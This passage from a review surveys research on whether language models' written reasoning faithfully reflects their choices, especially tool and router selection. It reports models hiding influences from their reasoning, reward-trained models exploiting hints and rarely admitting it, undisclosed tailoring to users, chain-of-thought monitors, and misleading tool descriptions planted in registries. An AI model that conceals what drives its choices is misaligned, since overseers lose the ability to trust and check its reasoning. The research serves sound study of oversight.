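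Mendi and Bent (2026) included this control for a related decision in *Why2Speak*. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. They compared the ordinary reasoning model with a version they fine-tuned to decide immediately.

| AUROC for predicting the decision | From the text alone | From activations before any output | From activations after reasoning |
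|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Decides immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

Before the reasoning model began to reason, its activations revealed hardly more about its tool decision than the text did. The version without reasoning shows how an early decision appears on the same measure. The figure of 0.976 calls for some caution because, as Mendi and Bent note, a probe at the end of the reasoning may be picking up what the model has just written. The same caution applies to the nearly perfect predictions at the end of the reasoning in *Therefore I am. I Think*.

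Without reasoning or fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Reasoning reduced this to 23.2 per cent, but the content of the reasoning explains only part of the difference. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Mendi and Bent therefore compared the model's own half-finished reasoning with filler and found that the real text had a modest but reliable effect. The fine-tuned version made the best decisions, scoring 0.620 against 0.536 on a scale that weights speaking and silence equally, but it produced no reasoning for an auditor to read.

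The two studies used closely related models but got opposite results when they tried to read the decision from the model before it reasoned. A likely explanation is that a model can compare a request with a short list of tools as it reads them, whereas Qwen3-8B had to write something before it could judge when to interrupt people. The tool study also lacked a text-only control, which may account for some of the difference.

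Some tool decisions also seem to have been open when the reasoning began. The predictions made before and after the reasoning disagreed on up to one request in five. Some of these disagreements will be errors by the early probe, and others will be cases where the model changed its decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, a third model that Esakkiraja and colleagues probed but did not steer, the early predictions agreed with the final ones less often.

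The lengths of the unsteered reasoning also suggest that steering flipped only the close decisions. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer for requests on which steering succeeded than for those on which it failed. For injected calls on When2Call, Qwen3-4B had written an average of 420 tokens about the requests that later flipped and 158 about those that didn't.

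The drop in AUROC early in the reasoning is weaker evidence that a decision had reopened. Each probe reads the activation at a single position, and a few words into the reasoning, that activation may mostly encode the next word. The model still has access to the earlier activations, so information about the decision could have become harder to read at that position without being lost.

### Answers that exist early and can still change

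Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether changing a model's reasoning changes an answer that a probe can read before the reasoning begins. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They probed the activations just before the reasoning, then altered the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test they replaced it with an ellipsis, and in another they edited it slightly to imply the wrong answer. The table averages the results over the five models.

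| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed without the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7 | 68 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1 | 18 |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24 | 36 |
| Logic | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6 | 32 |

The answer was almost perfectly readable before the reasoning began where reasoning did not improve accuracy, but harder to read where it did, especially in logic. *Reasoning Theater* reports a similar split in reasoning models. On easy recall questions, the models kept writing after a probe could already read their answer, while on difficult multi-step questions the reasoning was genuine. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes also registered a large shift.

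The anachronism row shows most clearly that an answer can be readable before the model reasons and still change. The probes could read the answer almost without error, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it. Yet a misleading rationale overturned 68 per cent of the answers that had been correct. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early "but held defeasibly".

The logic row shows a limit of the ellipsis test. The answer often couldn't be read from the model before it reasoned, but removing the reasoning changed only 6 per cent of answers. The models must have been able to work out many of these answers from the question when the prompt demanded one. So if an answer stays the same without its rationale, the model didn't need the written text to reach it, but it may not have reached it before the point where the text would have started.

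Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than random vectors of the same size did. Some of the resulting texts contain invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others the premises are true but the conclusion contradicts them. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that they are the cheapest. In these cases the vector can't have changed the answer through the written reasoning. But the vector was again active at every token, including those of the final answer, and Cox and colleagues leave open whether it acted on an early commitment or directly on the answer. SCOPE's forecasts sometimes contradicted its analyses in a similar way, without any steering.

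Cox and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of their models trained to reason at length. Its answers were considerably harder to read from the model before it reasoned on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed almost none of them, even on anachronisms. They suggest that such models decide more in the written text. The flips in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models, show that this can't be equally true of all such models.

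### Whether a tool is needed

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a probe to detect whether a model needs a tool, regardless of whether it then calls one. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or give the year of the first Moon landing. A hard one might be to multiply numbers in the billions or date a treaty that exists only in the tool's database. To label the tasks, they had each model attempt them without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a task only if the model failed it.

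Sun and colleagues trained the probe on 900 labelled tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. From the activations just before the response, it predicted whether a task needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The probe may partly be picking up on how hard the task looks, since a twelve-digit number is easy to spot. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole result, because AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks of the same difficulty level. But those tasks still differ in kind, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out superficial cues. Without retraining, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.80 on six outside sets of search questions, so it worked less well on unfamiliar requests.

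The models made poor use of this information. By default, Llama-3.3-70B called tools 1,482 times on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve without them. So information can be readable from a model's activations without determining what the model does. This is another reason to be cautious about early readings of a decision. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar result in a very small model trained on arithmetic puzzles. Probes could predict whether the model's final answer would be right, but steering it along the directions the researchers found did not consistently improve its reasoning.

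Sun and colleagues then asked the models to write, before acting, whether they could solve the task directly or needed a tool. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. The models wrote that they were going to call a tool but never produced a valid call, so they failed the tasks that required one. The written judgements may have been sound, and a system that treated the stated intention as an instruction might have avoided these failures.

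Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, Probe&Prefill, which uses the probe's prediction to choose how the model's response begins. If the predicted need for a tool is below a threshold, the software starts the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still act differently. With the threshold at 0.5, this method cut tool calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

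The corresponding averages for written reasoning look much worse. When the prompt also told the models to use tools only if necessary, reasoning first lowered the average by 15.8 points, but almost all of that drop comes from the two Llama models that stopped making valid calls. The Qwen models give a fairer comparison. The next table compares reasoning first, with no instruction to save calls, to the probe threshold that led to the most similar number of calls.

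| Model | Default | Reasoning first | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.2% with 2,118 calls | 83.4% with 1,024 calls | 84.8% with 1,026 calls |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% with 2,211 calls | 92.0% with 1,589 calls | 94.1% with 1,509 calls |

The probe is one or two points ahead here and adds less than a millisecond, while the written assessment uses extra tokens. Reasoning clearly helped in one case, raising the smallest model's accuracy from 21.2 to 55.7 per cent on tasks that need three dependent steps. The best probe setting reached 59.2 per cent on those tasks.

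### A probe against a written assessment

The probe had an advantage unrelated to whether an assessment is put into words, because it learned from 900 examples of what this particular model can and can't do, while the model had to assess itself without that feedback. Fine-tuning the models on the same 900 tasks did not reliably reduce their calls, but those examples showed only when to answer and when to call, with no written assessments. The comparison still lacks a model trained on the same labels to write an assessment before each decision. Training of this kind made a large difference to Pre-Route's small router.

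Another test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct compares the two sources of information more directly, because every method inserted the same opening sentences. Sun and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and used this number to choose the sentence. The model then answered 82.4 per cent of tasks correctly with 0.52 calls per task, against 84.8 per cent and 0.46 calls with the probe. Stated confidence was also coarse, because so many tasks received the same number that three of the five thresholds gave identical results. The test used a confidence score rather than a rationale, but the result suggests that the model's activations contain information about its own limits that it does not fully state when asked.

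For robustness, this means a system can make good decisions about tools without written reasons, at least on the kinds of task its probe has learned. The finding does only limited damage to the interpretability claim. If a model writes that it needs a calculator for an easy sum and then calls one, that reason may be an accurate account of why it made the call. Its activations contained the information that it could do the sum alone, but this didn't affect the choice, so a faithful explanation would not need to mention it.

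Probe&Prefill can mislead anyone who reads the log, because "I can solve this directly without using a tool" looks like the model's own judgement when the software actually inserted it after a score fell below a threshold. The sentence affects what the model does next, so it would pass a test of whether stated reasons influence behaviour, but it gives no reason an operator could check. To learn why the system skipped a tool, the operator would need the threshold and the probe's score, which is as hard to interpret as the score from any black-box classifier.

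## Influences on the choice that the rationale leaves out

Unlike probes, another kind of test doesn't require access to a model's activations. Researchers add something to the request that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition. They developed this test on exam questions, but it also suits component choice, where a tool's name, its place in the list or a promotional claim in its description may influence the choice.

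### Hints in exam questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for example by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of the naive view that the question leads to reasoning, which alone determines the answer. Turpin and colleagues rejected that view because a feature absent from the reasoning still affected the answer.

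*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. The team added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Routers such as Router-R1 and SCOPE may have the same problem, because their rewards don't depend on the content of the reasoning either.

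Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend heavily on how the responses are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 responses, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The figures therefore don't show that newer models acknowledge hints more often than older ones.

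In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A company that logs only a router's final explanation could therefore miss most of the acknowledgements in its full reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) covers newer models in a test closer to how agents work. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models for their views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and revealed the user's own leanings either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. When an answer matched those leanings, they checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, this was less common when the leanings came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage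 points.

The researchers had written the tool call themselves, so the test doesn't show how models choose tools. Some of the matching answers would also have been on the same side anyway, since there were only two sides and only 43 to 58 per cent of the counted answers matched. But the information was worded the same way in both places, so its source clearly affected what the models disclosed.

Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably produce disclosure. The instruction narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring to what the user's own message revealed increased.

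Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning helps to detect tailored answers. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 when given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Without the reasoning, its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower when the information was in the user's message, and not detectably lower when the information came from a tool.

### Clues that take some working out

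The main objection to these experiments is that the hints are too easy to use. A model can use "I think the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. If the model has to work out what a hint means, it needs to do so in writing, and the hint should appear in its reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It took mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and added one of 131 clues. One clue gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to count the phrase's 54 characters to get 4,056. METR classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less when it had to answer immediately.

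In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that models seldom hide work they need to do in writing. But METR counted a run as faithful if the model did either. A model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream and then did the clue's arithmetic correctly, one of METR's own illustrations, would pass. The models did not reliably pass the stricter test of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was complex. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which it acknowledges may have made them mention the clues more often.

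A separate detector, OpenAI's o3, did well even with easy clues. It was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and it identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that had not. The kind of problem probably helped, because when a model gives the right answer to a problem it can't solve, its text lacks a valid derivation, and a careful reader can notice the gap. There is no such gap when a model chooses a tool. "This tool returns weather forecasts, and the user wants a forecast" is a complete argument for the choice, even if the model chose the tool because it was listed first.

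Part of the dispute is over how to interpret written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that users should test its faithfulness before relying on it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short account can contain everything a model computes. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Allowing models to generate more text also increased how often they mentioned hints, to as much as 90 per cent in some settings.

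The objection is fair for minor influences, since an engineer doesn't need to know everything that made a router slightly more likely to choose the mathematics model. But an omission matters if the missing factor often changes the choice, and a larger budget doesn't help someone who has only the router's one rationale.

### Omissions from reasoning that the model needed

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning also omits important factors when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. In one task, Qwen3-8B used a patient's record to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time if it had to answer immediately. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured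 how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact in the record and p₀ is the share without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the fact. Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts when the record gives the patient's sex and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. R is then 0.2, so at least 100 of the 500 correct answers depended on the patient's sex. If only 10 of the 500 give it as a reason, which is 2 per cent, the disclosure score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that the reasoning cites the fact at least as often as this minimum requires.

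R was 0.19 for the patient's sex and 0.24 for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", and both disclosure scores were close to zero. A fact counted as disclosed only if the reasoning used it. Repeating it from the record was not enough, since models often copy out the whole record before they begin to reason.

The model needed to reason, but its reasoning left out facts that often changed the diagnosis. In a further experiment, the researchers took reasoning the model had written when the fact was missing from the record and cut it off where the answer had settled. They added the fact to the record without changing the reasoning. On average, this had about 7 per cent of the full effect on the answer for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have passed through the written reasoning. The patient's sex changed what the model wrote, and the changed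 text led to a different diagnosis without giving sex as a reason.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge a model's choices as it writes while the text remains plausible, so a reader checking the argument for logical holes may find none. The thyroid results fit this account, although Bürger and colleagues leave the mechanism open and can't tell which individual answers depended on the missing fact.

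These findings are compatible with METR's. METR's models had to work through the clue itself, whereas the diagnosis required reasoning about the whole record, and the patient's sex only had to influence the result. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor in question.

Most suspicious influences on component choice tilt it without requiring the model to work anything out, such as a preference for the first tool in a list or for one with a familiar name. METR's results would be more reassuring about an influence that did require calculation, such as a secret commission that a router had to work out before it could favour a supplier.

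### Five tools that do the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured these influences directly. They put together ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of the five could handle. Seven language models each wrote a short chain of thought and then called a tool. The researchers rotated the list of tools so that each tool came first once for every request.

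They measured bias as the distance from an even spread of choices:

δ = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

Here Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. Position bias is the same quantity calculated for the five positions in the list. A model that always picks the same tool has a tool bias of ½ · (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8. Its position bias is zero because the rotation moves that tool through every position. The two values are reversed for a model that always picks the first tool in the list.

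| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Either of these rigid habits would give an average of 0.4, so most of the models were fairly close to them. They tended to favour one tool in some groups and to rely on position in others. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the size of the bias may have changed since.

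Every tool in a group can do the job, so none of these choices is a mistake, and accuracy tests would not detect the bias. The bias matters to suppliers who lose business and to an operator who wants to know why one service receives most of the traffic.

Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the tools' names and descriptions. Changing the descriptions shifted the choices most, while changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was also how closely its description matched the request. A rationale that cites the description may therefore be partly right. But a linear model of seven features, including this one, explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in popularity.

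Training can add an influence that does not appear in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one language-identification tool, and the tool's share of choices in its group rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. An operator could not discover this cause by comparing the rationale with the prompt.

Blankenstein and colleagues did not count how often the rationales mentioned position or a familiar name, so their study completes the first two steps of the hint test but not the third. They only remark, in discussing future work, that a preliminary inspection suggested the models often don't explicitly justify their choice of a specific tool.

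A reader could notice that such a rationale explains why the request needs a weather service but not why it needs this particular one. Some of Router-R1's rationales had the same gap. The reader would have to rerun the request with the list in a different order to discover that the service's position determined the choice.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that also makes the choice easier to explain. A separate model lists the tools that could handle the request, and software picks one of them at random, so an operator knows that chance alone decided between the listed tools. In their tests, over 99 per cent of the listed tools were suitable, although the lists omitted about 11 per cent of the suitable ones.

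### Canary tools

A tool's name or description can lead a model to make an error when one tool is right and another only looks right. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted flawed copies of real tools among the real ones. Each copy, called a canary, has one kind of flaw, so a call to it indicates which property the model did not account for. The table lists the six types of canary and how often models called each one when it was available. The "hosted" column gives the average for six commercial models.

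| Canary type | Flaw in the planted tool | Property it tests | Hosted (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | claims far more power than the task needs | whether the claims are credible and relevant | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Prerequisite blindness | needs authorisation that the description doesn't mention | unstated requirements | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
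| Granularity trap | handles only one fixed case, such as one city's weather | scope | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Semantic decoy | sounds like the real tool but returns old stored data | what the description says the tool does | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Temporal decoy | carries an outdated year or version | how current the tool is | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Parameter trap | requires an input the model can't supply | whether the inputs are available | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

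The commercial models mostly avoided tools with a visible defect but were much more susceptible to inflated claims. For example, GPT-4.1 called an "advanced" converter instead of the ordinary one to convert 5 miles to kilometres.

Whether that is an error is debatable. If two converters have no stated cost and one is described as more accurate, choosing it is reasonable unless there is reason to doubt the description. The mirage shows that models accept descriptions as true, which is a greater weakness in an open marketplace than in a company's own list of tools.

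Each model attempted 120 tasks three times with the canaries chosen for each task. The next table gives the share of these 360 runs in which the model called at least one canary, calculated from the paper's counts. The third column gives the share of the runs with a canary call in which the model then switched to a correct tool.

| Model | Called a canary (% of runs) | Then switched (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
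|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.1 | 82 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9 | 36 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.4 | 68 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4 | 63 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 55 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 37 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 18 | 23 |

A larger or more expensive model was not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash called canaries less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 did about as badly as the two small models. Across all runs with a canary call, models completed 52 per cent of tasks if they switched to a correct tool and 16 per cent if they didn't.

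The other tools on the list also affected the choice. When all six types were present for every task, GPT-4.1 called the mirage in 28.6 per cent of cases instead of 57.9. For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the average share of calls that went to canaries rose from 29 to 72 per cent. A router's behaviour with one set of tools may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

The study can't show whether models that reason are less susceptible. Anand and Chattaraj ran every model on its provider's default settings and didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size, age and training.

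They present canaries as a test of reasoning, but they infer the weakness from the models' calls alone, without examining their written reasons. If a model calls a news search marked 2023 when asked for the latest news, it may have ignored the date, or noticed it and assumed it was only part of the name. A faithful rationale might help tell these cases apart.

For most canary types, a reader with the list of tools could catch the mistake without a faithful rationale, because the list shows the outdated year, the single city or the impossible input. A reader with only the rationale would often have no reason to suspect a mistake, since "I will search for the latest news" is a sensible plan with either tool. The missing authorisation requirement is harder to spot even with the list, because the tool's description omits it.

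### Misleading descriptions in an open marketplace

Canaries are fixed, but in an open registry, outsiders can add tools and revise their descriptions in response to what gets chosen. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, simulated such a registry and calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, an upper bound on a selection system's true success rate. Certificates more often guarantee a minimum level of performance.

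The four models tested had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each chose a suitable tool more than 69 per cent of the time when the set of tools was unaltered. With misleading tools in the registry, the certified maximum for this rate was about 20 per cent under the two most damaging conditions. In one, the added tools seemed more trustworthy than they were, and in the other, many similar entries crowded out the useful ones.

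The drop from 69 to 20 per cent overstates the effect on a single choice, because the lower figure requires ten suitable choices in a row while the registry keeps changing. In a single round with one of the models, the certified maximum fell from 81 per cent without added tools to between 50 and 55 per cent with them. That is still a severe loss, but it concerns small models facing an adaptive opponent, so it doesn't predict error rates for frontier models in ordinary use.

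Some failures occurred before the model chose, because a search step had already dropped every suitable tool from the shortlist. When Yeon and colleagues ensured that the shortlist always contained a suitable tool, the maximum over ten rounds rose only to 43 per cent for the tools that seemed trustworthy. The model often chose an unsuitable tool even when a suitable one was available. None of the five defences they tried raised the maximum above 50 per cent under either of the two worst conditions.

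A faithful rationale offers limited protection against false tool descriptions. A router might write that it chose a booking tool because the tool was described as offering the most complete service, and that could be the true reason. The reader would learn why the router chose the tool, but not that the description was false. Finding that out requires information from outside the rationale, such as the publisher's identity or a record of what the tool did on earlier requests.

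## Testing whether stated reasons predict and drive the choice

A rationale can fail by omitting something that influenced the choice or by giving a reason that had no effect on it. To detect the second failure, researchers either test whether someone who reads the reason can predict what the model does in other cases, or change whatever the reason mentions and see whether the choice changes. In most of these experiments, the model chooses from a short list of answers, much as a router chooses from a list of components.

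### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanations given by 18 language models help predict their answers to similar cases. Each model read a short case, such as a patient's record or an employee's profile, chose one of two answers (for example, that the patient does or does not have heart disease) and explained its choice. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once from the original case and answer alone and once with the explanation as well. In most of the tests, the two cases differed in at most two details and both came from real data, which kept the combinations of details realistic.

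If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalized gain is

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

G is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the rationales deliver. Suppose a predictor forecasts a help-desk router's choices on 100 altered requests and gets 70 right without the rationales and 79 right with them. The gain is 9 of a possible 30, so G is 0.30. For a more predictable router, a rise from 90 to 93 would also give 0.30. If the rationales lowered the score from 70 to 64, G would be −0.20, meaning they had misled the predictor.

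Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
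| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the largest gain. Size mattered for very small models, and the gain rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Making GPT-5.2 reason longer didn't raise its gain.

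The Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces also helped the predictors, though less than the explanations the models wrote for the user. The traces averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so the useful parts may have been harder to find in the traces.

These are averages, and some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6 to 15 per cent of cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car that could not stop should drive on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

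### Where the predictive value comes from

An explanation that improves predictions of a model's behaviour helps an operator anticipate how a router will treat next week's requests. Better prediction is also some evidence that the explanation is faithful, since a made-up reason would often point to the wrong cases. But a reason can predict a choice well without causing it, as with the euro sign at the help desk.

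Mayne and colleagues tested how much the predictive gain depends on which model wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, leaving 88 to 95 per cent of the original. The second model had no access to the first model's internal processing, so most of the predictive value must come from what a sensible explanation of that answer contains, whichever model writes it.

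Explanations may help partly by making predictors less likely to expect a change that doesn't happen. In cases where the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a new one 17 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with one. Any reasonable explanation of the first answer might persuade a predictor that a small change in the case won't matter.

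The remaining few points could reflect a model's knowledge of itself. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

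Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Three models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and a predictor then forecast each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the first answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4.5 for an explanation written afterwards.

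Much of this benefit again carried over between models, so the result supports writing the reason first less strongly than it first appears. Llama 3's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. Step-by-step reasoning tends to show what the passage does and doesn't contain, which helps predict any competent reader's answers. Both studies also used language models as predictors, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results would match human understanding.

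The tests by Mayne and colleagues also list every relevant detail in the case, which makes the likely reasons easy to guess, but real causes can be much stranger. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". This kind of influence is more like a router's preference for a familiar tool name than a doctor's weighing of symptoms.

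Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using tens of thousands of such findings. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described effects that often didn't exist. In a separate test, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change each model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Any special knowledge models may have of their own reasons added little in the first study and nothing measurable in this one.

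### Supplying the missing fact

Testing whether a reason matters to a choice requires changing something the reason refers to. When a model rules out an option, the stated reason is often that the option lacks something, which an experimenter can then supply. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave models a question with short profiles of four or six candidates. After the model picked one, Rastogi asked which candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

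One question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. It wrote that it had ruled out the 1921 film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi repeated the question under five conditions.

| Condition | Sentence added | Profile edited | Llama's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
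| R0 | none | none | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R1 | the director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| R2 | an irrelevant sentence of similar length | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R3 | the director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans*, which Llama hadn't mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R4 | the same irrelevant sentence | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

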